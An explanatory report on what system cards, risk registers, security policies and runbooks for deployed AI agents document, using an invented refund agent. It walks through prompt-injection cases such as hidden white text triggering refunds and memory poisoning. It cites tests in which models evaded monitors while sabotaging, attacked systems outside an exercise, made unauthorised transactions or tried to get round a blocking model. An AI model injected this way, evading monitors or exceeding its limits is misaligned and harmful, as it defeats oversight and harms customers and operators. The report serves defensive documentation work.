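# System cards, risk registers and incident-response runbooks for deployed AI agents: what they should document and how to judge their completeness

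## What are these documents, and why do agents need their own?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. An ordinary chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can itself send a message, change a database record or pay out money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or given major new agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Businesses use agents in sales, personnel work, IT support and customer service, where a wrong action can do damage before anyone has looked at it.

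An organisation that runs an agent can describe the agent's safety in four kinds of document. A security policy sets out the rules and commitments by which an organisation protects a system and handles vulnerabilities. A system card is a published account of how the organisation tested an AI system, what risks it found and what safeguards the system has. A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with an estimate, controls, an owner and a decision to accept or treat it. A runbook, which some organisations call a playbook, lists the steps responders follow for a given type of incident.

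| Document | What a reader can learn from it | Usual authors | Usual readers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | What the organisation promises | Security and legal staff | Customers, auditors, researchers who have found a flaw | Partly: the commitments, seldom the internal rules |
| System card | What testers tried and what they found | Safety and evaluation teams | Buyers, researchers, regulators | Yes |
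| Risk register | What danger remains, and who accepted it | Risk and security staff, with an owner for each entry | Managers, executives, auditors | Rarely |
| Runbook | What to do when something goes wrong | Security and operations engineers | Whoever is on duty | Rarely |

Organisations have a practical reason to keep registers and runbooks private, because both would help an attacker. A register lists weaknesses that the organisation has decided to leave open, and a runbook may reveal what sets off an alarm. Even much less sensitive material can carry this risk. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) warns that too much detail could let malicious readers reverse-engineer a system. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can seldom read which dangers a company chose to accept, though they can often read what it promises and what it tested.

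### An invented support agent

An online retailer might have a support agent that handles 10,000 customer emails a day. Each email starts the agent automatically. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, issues a refund if one seems due, and sends a reply. It can refund up to $200 on its own, but a staff member must approve anything larger. About one email a day contains an attempt at prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them as if its user had given them.

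This modest automation roughly fits Staufer and colleagues' criteria for agency, which require a system to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a broad goal, be able to change things in the world and cope with vague instructions. An email about a lost parcel takes exactly three calls: the lookup, the refund and the reply. Staufer and colleagues also grade autonomy in five levels by the human's role, with "approver" at level four and "observer" at level five. The retailer's staff are observers for a refund of $199 and approvers for one of $201, so a single label for the agent's autonomy would mislead.

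The Index would still exclude this agent, because it covers only general-purpose products that are publicly available. Its findings therefore describe the platforms a retailer might use to build a support agent. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of narrower agents that businesses configure for themselves, whose documents few outsiders see.

### Risks, controls and alerts

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. The $200 limit and the approval step above it are both controls. Inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no direct action to change its severity, according to *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). For the support agent, this is the risk from a refund tool with no upper limit and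 nobody watching it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working.

If each email can trigger only one refund, the limit caps the retailer's loss from a successful injection at $200 in refunds. One successful injection a day would cost at most $73,000 a year. The limit does not stop a hidden instruction from making the agent look up another customer's order and put the home address in its reply, which may be the worse outcome.

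Inherent risk is hard to observe. Quinn and colleagues point out that an enterprise has usually taken at least small steps already, and they mostly work with "current risk", meaning risk that management has partly addressed. A retailer, for example, would not switch off every control on live customer email just to measure the inherent risk. Testing before release can come closer. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, gives a rough before-and-after comparison between an early version of the model with minimal safety mitigations and the version the company launched.

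NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry offers several definitions, including the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and performed its responses. Under that definition, a filter planned for next quarter does not reduce residual risk today. A response can also be a decision to accept the risk. Quinn and colleagues' sample register includes the theft of a computer from a reception area, which the fictional company accepts at a cost of $0. The risk stays the same size, but a named person is answerable for it. Under the definition in NIST's *Risk Register* glossary entry, accepted risks belong in the record along with the others. A register that lists only problems under repair omits the entries an outside reader would most want to see.

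Other terms apply once the system is running. Telemetry is the set of records the system emits, such as prompts, tool calls and identities. An alert is a signal from a rule or classifier that somebody should look at an event, such as five refunds to one payment card within an hour. Triage is deciding whether an alert is a real incident, how severe it is and who must act. If the incident is real, the next step is containment, which means stopping it from spreading before anyone has removed its cause.

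Thin documentation first causes problems during triage. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, argues that responders need to understand the whole system to triage a flaw correctly and judge its impact. An engineer who has read only about the language model cannot tell whether five refunds to one card are an attack or the normal result of a cancelled group order.

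### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of a shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a model card of one or two pages with each trained model. They complained that people had discovered serious errors in commercial systems, including face recognition, only after the systems were in use, and that the documentation gave buyers little warning. They compared this with electronics, where a component comes with a datasheet on its performance under different test conditions.

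"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes that a model card cover the model's version and maker, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the factors that may change its performance, the metrics, the training and evaluation data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper recommends breaking down results by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, because an average can hide a failure that affects a few people. The intended readers include engineers, policymakers and people affected by the model's output who might want a remedy. The paper gives two examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Models like these take one input and return one judgement, and a page or two covers much of what a user needs to know.

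Larger products did not fit the format. In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed "System Cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to describe a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. Their employer, Meta, published a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued that a card for an image classifier alone does not describe how a team uses it, which may be to flag harmful content or to recommend posts. The company conceded that a card can go out of date because such systems change constantly, and suggested time stamps as a partial remedy.

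OpenAI used the name for a different kind of document. Its GPT-4 system card is a long report on risks and tests. In a footnote, OpenAI credits both earlier formats and counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, separates improvements to the model from safeguards around it, such as ChatGPT refusing a request before it reaches the generator. In 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Microsoft issued similar material as "Transparency Notes" and Google favoured model cards with separate safety documents. No common standard defines the term. A plain-language account of feed ranking and a technical report on dangerous capabilities can both be called system cards, so a buyer who asks a supplier for "the system card" could receive very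 different documents.

Runbooks have a separate, older origin in computer operations, where staff kept written procedures for routine jobs and for recovering from faults. Security teams adopted the practice for break-ins and malicious software. Their procedures tend to assume that an intruder has stolen a password or planted a program, so responders lock the account or remove the program. In the refund case, the agent uses its own valid credentials and a tool it has permission to use, and only the reason for the payment is wrong. A responder who follows a runbook for stolen passwords will find no problem with the logins, because nobody has broken in.

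### Why the model's documents do not cover the agent

Sidhpurwala and colleagues use the common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs wheels and steering to be useful. In an agent, most of these other parts belong to the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and limits. Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000. The model is the same and its model card is as accurate as before, but one successful prompt injection can now cost ten times as much. Or suppose an engineer adds a memory so that the agent can keep notes on returning customers. An instruction hidden in an email on Monday may then be saved in the notes and take effect on Thursday, when a responder who examines that day's email will find nothing harmful in it.

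An agent's behaviour also depends on the material it reads, which the model's developer cannot know in advance. Staufer and colleagues describe how security researchers found in 2025 that content on a malicious web page could act as commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. They conclude that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities. Only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card. Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

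Responsibility is also split, because a business often builds its agent on another company's platform, which runs a third company's model. HubSpot's Breeze, one such platform, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Whether a human checks a payment therefore depends on a setting the business chose. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product. The platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model, so neither could write a complete card alone. Only the business that switched on the refunds can write the register entry about them.

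Model-level testing is still useful. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a careful test of one model informs the assessment of many agents. A retailer has neither the staff nor the access to repeat that work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest a sensible division, in which the model card becomes a linked part of the system card and the deployer documents what it has added.

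*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) makes a stronger criticism, that model cards and system cards alike only describe a system and don't bind a deployed agent to rules. Two agents built on the same model behave differently under different rules, but organisations scatter those rules across contracts, risk registers and process documents, which stop matching the live configuration over time. The paper proposes a machine-readable file that lists what an agent may do, what it may not do and when it must escalate to a person. Its schema and worked examples from finance, healthcare and defence show that such a file can be written, but not that it prevents incidents. The criticism holds even if an organisation doesn't adopt the file. Documents in any format need traceability, which means that a reader can follow each documented risk to a control, an alert, a runbook step and a test.

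### One email, four documents

Suppose a customer's email asks where a parcel is, but also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund $180. The sum is below the approval limit, and the retailer's agent pays it. The retailer's security policy promises that text in a customer's email can never authorise a payment, and gives an address where researchers can report flaws. Its system card reports that the safeguards stopped most, but not all, hidden instructions of this kind in tests before launch. Its risk register has an entry for refunds below the limit that are triggered by hidden instructions, with the head of customer support as owner and a signed decision to accept what the safeguards miss. An automated check finds that the parcel is on schedule and raises an alert about the refund. The engineer on duty follows the runbook to check the email for hidden text,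 switch off the refund tool while leaving replies running, save the logs and search for other refunds with the same pattern. She may later notice that the policy made an absolute promise that the retailer's own tests had already shown it could not keep.

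## What should the system card of an agent contain?

A useful system card consists of entries that a reader can check against other information. The engineer in the refund case could spot the false promise in the policy because the retailer had reported in its system card that some hidden instructions got through in tests. If the retailer had written only that its agent "resists manipulation", she would have had nothing to compare the promise with.

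Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each agent in their index, including its tools, memory, approval requirements, emergency stops, sandboxing and third-party tests. The table below covers many of the same topics, with invented details for the retailer's agent.

| Entry | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness version | "Powered by leading AI" | Names the model release, the harness release and the version of the standing instructions |
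| Tools and permissions | "Connects to your order system" | Can read any order, refund the card used for that order, and email the person who wrote in |
| Autonomy and approval | "A human stays in the loop" | Refunds up to $200 alone; staff approve larger sums; nobody reads replies before they go out |
| Memory | "Learns from every contact" | None; each email starts a fresh session |
| Identity | "We value transparency" | Signs replies as an automated assistant; has its own account in the payment system |
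| Sandboxing | "Runs in a secure environment" | Can reach the order database, payment service and mail server, and nothing else |
| Monitoring | "Round-the-clock monitoring" | Logs every tool call; automated checks cover every refund but not every reply |
| Stop mechanism | "Full control at all times" | The engineer on duty can switch off refunds alone, or the whole agent, within a minute |
| Evaluations | "Rigorous testing" | 400 injected emails, five attempts each, with the live settings, and the number that succeeded |
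| Outside testing | "Reviewed by experts" | Names the testers, their dates, their access and what they found |
| Known incidents | "No major incidents" | Date, cause, customers affected and the fix |
| Limits | "AI can make mistakes" | Nobody has tested attachments, or emails in languages other than English |
| Change log | "Updated September 2026" | Each change, its date and the tests that staff repeated afterwards |

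### What runs, and what it can reach

A system card should list the harness version beside the model version because the same model can behave very differently in two harnesses. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (instructions that come before any user's message) includes safety rules, than through the API with no system prompt.

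OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable widely released model, reports a larger effect. OpenAI placed several models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke errors. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a text that lists when the model must ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The cases were deliberately hard, so these rates do not predict ordinary use. In these tests, however, the policy removed about four-fifths of the older model's failures, and a deployer could edit or delete it.

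An entry on tools should name each action the agent can take and what it can act on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with an agent that could browse the web and run code, is a good early example. At launch, OpenAI limited the agent's command-line tool to requests that fetched images or certain datasets. A reader can infer that an attacker using hidden instructions would have trouble uploading a stolen file through that tool. OpenAI also warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. The retailer's agent has the same problem on a small scale, since leaking a customer's address takes both order lookup and email.

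A card should make clear whether the model has been trained to ask for approval or whether software prevents it from acting without approval. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before actions such as making purchases and sending emails. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. These results are good, but the next model may behave differently. The retailer's payment service rejects any refund above $200 that lacks a staff member's approval, so that limit holds however the model behaves.

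The card's section on memory should state what the agent keeps, for how long, and who or what can write to its memory. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's memory off for the 2025 agent so that injections could not extract its contents, but that option is less attractive for agents meant to work continuously. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card on "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work through email, text messages and Slack. In one test, a dot received a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, while the limits of its authority changed without an explicit announcement. Monitors flagged moderate breaches of scope, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the result suggests that single-task scores are a poor guide to how an agent will behave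 over weeks of continuous work.

A system card should document how the agent identifies itself to the people and systems it deals with. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, that agent cryptographically signs its web requests, but the requests can also carry a generic label resembling that of the Chrome browser. A website that checks only the label would take the agent for a person. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not reveal by default that they are AI. Inside the retailer, if the agent shares a login with the support staff, nobody can later tell from the payment records who issued a refund.

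### Limits on the running agent

A sandbox is a restricted environment that confines what a program can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers a coding model, lists sandboxing and configurable network access as product protections, separate from the model's safety training. Because network access is configurable, a customer can open it and remove the default protection, so the card needs to document the default setting and who can change it.

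The system card should state how much of the agent's activity the monitor covers and how often it misses something. OpenAI reports that it monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, and that the monitor reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as well as its actions. The most urgent alerts page the security team. OpenAI then instructed the model to carry out sabotage while avoiding detection. A monitor tuned to that test, with access to the whole record, missed almost nothing. The production system did less well, and the model had some success in keeping its actions below the level that pages a person. Readers told only that "we monitor all activity" would not learn that an action can be recorded without anyone being paged.

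The stop mechanism an agent needs depends on whether anyone is watching it. ChatGPT agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation. Nobody watches the retailer's agent, so its card has to name a member of staff who can stop it and say what happens to actions already under way, since switching off the agent will not recall a refund that has reached the bank. A developer can also test whether an agent responds to a withdrawn permission. OpenAI changed the permissions or scope partway through 49 tasks given to dots, and the agents adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. Those 17 successes are encouraging, but too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

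### Evaluations and outside testing

The entry on evaluations should give the tested version, the number of cases, the number of failures, and any reason to doubt that the test resembles real use. One such reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it may be in a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced such awareness, the gap in flags remained. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own coding work, but weaker evidence about how they compare in customer service.

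A system card should describe outside tests in the same detail, especially the access testers had. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI included that conclusion in its card. If OpenAI had reported only that Apollo tested the model and found little misbehaviour, readers would have been more reassured than Apollo thought justified.

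The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its actions. Even so, the drop is a strong reason for deployers to write an agent's limits into its instructions and quote those instructions in its system card.

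### How to read a prompt-injection result

Companies often report injection results as a single percentage, but these percentages aren't always comparable, partly because the attacks tested differ. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions in 99.5% of synthetic examples on web pages, but in 95% of cases that drew on the work of human testers. It resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data before leaking it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that a later model likewise had low failure rates when attackers typed their instructions directly, and higher ones when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they would for a support agent that reads strangers' emails.

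The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The retailer receives about one injection a day, so it should expect at least one to succeed within a few months, and the chance over a full year is about 97%. The expected number of successes in the year is between three and four. With a $200 cap on each, that is up to about $730 in refunds, which the retailer may be happy to accept, but it might not accept the disclosure of three or four customers' home addresses.

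Real attempts are seldom independent. SuperAlign, a secondary source, reports figures it attributes to Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably attacks succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and failed on all 200 attempts in others. A formula that assumes independence can overstate the danger from repeating an attack that has already failed, and understate the danger from someone who studies each failure and rewrites the attack.

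The success rate also depends on the safeguards and harness. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding setting, it was zero with or without them. A reader who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk from an agent that clicks through web pages.

Whoever reads an injection result should look for five facts:

- which attacks the testers used, and whether they came from people or from software
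- whether the attackers could adapt after a failure
- how many attempts they had per scenario
- whether the production safeguards were on
- which harness and tools the agent had

Astra's results show why. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model failed to withstand 0.21% of indirect attacks. In a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on a scenario was 8.5% with safeguards enabled, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% would give about 3%, so repetition explains only part of the difference, and the Gray Swan attacks were probably harder as well. They were also a fixed collection, and an attacker who tailored new ones to Astra might do better.

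Results of zero need the most careful interpretation. OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails in 100 runs, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. In a second test, an automated attacker rewrote each email after seeing how the agent had responded, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. A common rule of thumb is that if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 0.02% for 16,600 emails. But emails within one run are not independent, because the first few may make the agent more likely to resist later ones. Counting each run as one trial gives only 100 trials, so the share of runs with a successful attack could be as high as 3%.

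Test results also depend on the attacker, which here was a version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same approach, and a model may do better against a familiar kind of attacker than an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's human testers found weaknesses in dots, some of which remained at launch. In its account of the email tests, OpenAI does not specify whether the production safeguards were running, an omission of the kind the list above is meant to expose.

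### Incidents, limits and the change log

An entry on a past incident should describe what went wrong, the fix, and the test that would now catch a recurrence. OpenAI's Astra card partly does this for the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models under test attacked systems outside their assigned task. OpenAI then built an evaluation that set very hard security problems and planted an illicit shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted services in one kind of exercise provide limited evidence about other tasks. A much shorter entry would do for the retailer: on a given date, a hidden instruction caused 14 wrongful refunds, staff now strip invisible text from emails, and the test set includes 20 emails with hidden instructions.

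Among the limits a system card reports, a reader should look for results that got worse. Companies have less reason to publish these than general warnings, so publishing them is a sign of candour. Astra received fewer flags than its predecessor overall but more for searching for passwords and access keys. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it should have refused, compared with 98% for one version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated and helped with benign and dual-use security work at the highest rate.

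A change log helps readers avoid comparing results from different versions of a test. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI added results from slightly revised versions of several alignment tests. One of these measures how often an agent tries to get round a second model that has blocked an unsafe command. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5% in the original test and 7.3% in the revised one. Anyone who compared one model's old figure with another's new figure would see progress or decline that came partly from the change in the test. Anthropic's log for Claude Opus 4.5 identifies changes by section number and even includes a corrected figure caption. A retailer's log doesn't need that much detail, but it should always record an increase in the refund limit.

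### Three published documents compared

The 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent is out of date, but its layout is still worth copying. OpenAI named three risks of the product: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from users. It listed the protections against each in one table, which shows, for example, that user confirmations guard against both injections and mistakes. A deployer could use that table as the first draft of a risk register. The card's main weakness is that its injection scores measure the model alone, so they do not show how many attacks would also have got past the filters, confirmations and network limits that OpenAI describes.

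OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is the short document that a busy buyer is most likely to read. It presents seven findings and openly reports some bad news, notably that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but it gives little detail on agents. OpenAI writes that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate, attack set or number of attempts. It also claims fewer unauthorised transactions without giving a rate. The overview doesn't cover memory, identity towards third parties or how a customer stops an agent. The full card has the figures, including the 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions that would interest a retailer most. Its summary also warns that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests can show, but the matching paragraph of the overview omits this warning. The overview is a reasonable guide to what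 OpenAI considers important, but it doesn't give enough evidence to justify approving a refund tool.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, from the same month, describes a model that customers will put into many different agents. According to its executive summary, Anthropic tested agent behaviour in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in computer use, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Testing without safeguards is a sound way to compare models, because a strong filter can hide a model's weaknesses, but the results don't show how often attacks succeed against the finished product. The comparison with Opus 5 is also of little use until the reader has found that model's rate.

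The appendix on dots is the closest thing to a system card for an agent published that September. OpenAI tested dots with their own harness and confirmation policy, on risks that come from working continuously. OpenAI acknowledges known vulnerabilities and explains that it launched anyway because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, together with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels, and because testers often could not reproduce them. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing the attacks, but customers can act on one part of it immediately by not giving a dot very permissive instructions.

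### The case for recording access, logs and patches

In "Blueprints of Trust", Sidhpurwala and colleagues object that most system cards focus on the model and omit access control, isolation, patch levels, logging and retention, and rate limits. They also complain that cards don't mention the security and safety incidents fixed in the current release. Their example is an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Its risk may depend less on the model than on who can read the document store, how widely its connectors reach and how long it caches answers. If such an assistant leaks a contract, a responder with a full card could trace the leak to the cache instead of spending a day examining the model.

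The paper proposes a card with three essential parts. A "system blueprint" covers architecture, data flows, component versions and intended scope. A hazard analysis lists each known hazard with its probability and safeguards. A record of fixes gives an identifier to every flaw that developers have repaired. Security vulnerabilities use existing CVE numbers, and safety hazards get new numbers such as ASH-2025-0142. In the paper, that number identifies a flaw in a fictional health chatbot, which users trick into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrity wellness trends. The sample change log names the hazard, the strengthened filter and the new line in the system prompt. An earlier entry usefully records that an adjustment for speed affected no safety components.

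The criticism was somewhat too broad as a description of published cards, even in 2025. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent had already covered network limits, memory and confirmations, and the 2026 appendix on dots describes the harness in more detail. The criticism is more accurate about routine operational facts. The appendix gives no retention period for logs and no record of patches, though OpenAI refers readers to the main card for the shared safeguards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer a proof of concept and an invented scenario, but no evidence that such cards shorten real incidents. They also make "the agentic architecture" an optional component, but it should be compulsory for an agent that can issue refunds, because the architecture determines which emails can trigger which payments.

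Keeping all this current is a lot of work, and an outdated card can mislead a responder more than a missing one. The paper proposes generating the card automatically, in a format that software can read, from the same files that configure the system. A company could then block a release if the card lacked a security contact or if a filter had reverted to an older version. This would work well for factual entries such as the refund limit in the retailer's card, which would come straight from the setting that enforces it. Software cannot decide which limits and regressions deserve a reader's attention, so somebody still has to write those parts.

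### Publishing without helping attackers

Like Meta, OpenAI worries about malicious readers, and it withheld the specific attacks that testers had used against ChatGPT agent to avoid giving "a roadmap for future attackers". It publishes a summary of a more detailed internal report on its safeguards against the most serious misuse.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply with the history of open-source software. Early critics feared that public code would help attackers, but they say openness helped people find flaws sooner and fix them faster. They recommend "open design and closed exploit details". Developers would publish the design, the evaluation methods and the hazards in general terms, but share test prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards only with trusted parties. The comparison with software is imperfect because a programmer can often close a hole in ordinary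 code with one patch, whereas a phrase that fools a language model may keep working in slightly altered forms through several versions. This difference strengthens the argument for withholding working attacks, but does little to justify silence about permissions or past incidents.

To decide whether to publish a detail, a retailer can ask whether the control would still work if every attacker knew about it. The rule that staff must approve refunds above $200 would still work. Publishing the exact figure may encourage requests for $199, but a patient fraudster could discover it anyway. The retailer can also safely publish the list of tools, the absence of memory, the share of actions it monitors, how long it keeps logs, its injection test results and the method behind them, and incidents it has already fixed. It should withhold the rule that raises an alert at five refunds to one card within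 an hour, since anyone who knew it would stop at four. It should also withhold the wording of successful test emails and any unfixed flaw that is easy to exploit. These details belong in an internal version of the card, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest producing from the same data as the public one. An auditor or a large customer could read the internal version under a confidentiality agreement.

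## What do security policies promise, and what must be written down by law?

A security policy consists mostly of statements about what an organisation will do, whereas a system card reports on past tests. A reader can check such a statement only if it specifies who must do what, by when, and which event triggers the duty. The retailer's promise that text in a customer's email can never authorise a payment is easy to check, because one refund authorised by hidden text in an email would disprove it. The statement "We take your security seriously" is impossible to check, because no event could show that the retailer had broken it.

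Three kinds of published policy are relevant to AI agents. Developers of the most capable models write frontier safety frameworks, which cover catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. Companies that sell software to other businesses run trust centres, which are web pages that collect their security certificates and commitments for buyers. Many kinds of organisation publish vulnerability-disclosure policies, which tell outside researchers how to report a flaw and how the organisation will respond.

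### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In these reports, the company assesses the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards work. Anyone can check the publication dates, and a gap of more than six months between consecutive reports would breach the promise.

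Anthropic's promise of external review is harder to check. The company must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning it leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, using its threshold for automating AI research. Its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, decide whether the redactions are significant. Outsiders can see whether a review appeared but may not know whether one was required. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so some insiders could object.

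When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy deviations later. A deployer could usefully make the same commitment for its own system card. However, Anthropic's version allows months to pass between a change and its disclosure, which would be too slow for a change to a refund limit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It opens with statements such as "We build for safety at every step and share our learnings", which nobody outside the company could show to be false. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI also planned to publish a Safeguards Report with each new model launch, describing its safeguards and assessing how well they work. This plan is easier to check because launches are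 public, so outsiders would notice if a report was missing, though they might not notice if it lacked detail.

Neither framework has much to do with a wrongful refund of $180. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns elsewhere. A supplier's frontier framework is therefore little evidence that a retailer's support agent is safe.

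### Trust centres and vulnerability disclosure

A trust centre usually offers security certificates, a list of subcontractors that handle customer data, and short statements about encryption, backups and staff access. Some suppliers release full audit reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The statements are often vague about timing. Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned security measures, published alongside an earlier version of its scaling policy, has similar entries. One was to audit its cloud systems regularly and "promptly remediate any identified gaps". Anthropic labelled these plans non-binding, and neither "regularly" nor "promptly" gives a reader a date to check. A retailer could write instead that its security team will fix any critical flaw in the payment service within 14 days of confirming it.

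Certificates in a trust centre are more specific, but each covers only certain systems over a certain period. If auditors examined the retailer's order database in 2025 and the refund agent went live in 2026, the certificate provides no evidence about the agent. The buyer needs to know which systems the auditors examined and when the audit period ended.

A vulnerability-disclosure policy normally gives a contact address, lists the systems that researchers may test, sets rules for testing and promises not to sue people who follow them. A bug-bounty policy adds payment for useful reports. The retailer might promise to "acknowledge every report within three working days". This is among the easiest promises to check, because the researcher knows when the report was sent and when the reply arrived. Other bug-bounty promises are much harder to check. For example, Anthropic aims for its internal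 testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all its bounty participants combined, but only Anthropic can compare the two sets of findings.

Security teams wrote many disclosure policies with faulty code in mind, but an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may have no faulty code. The retailer's policy should therefore state whether its scope includes successful prompt injections. The policy should also explain how to test for prompt injection, because a researcher who demonstrates the flaw on the live system will have taken real money. Dummy orders with refunds that go to a test account would avoid this.

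### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

A company can later drop even a precise promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment dated from the policy's first version, published in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

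The company dropped that general pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A duty to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
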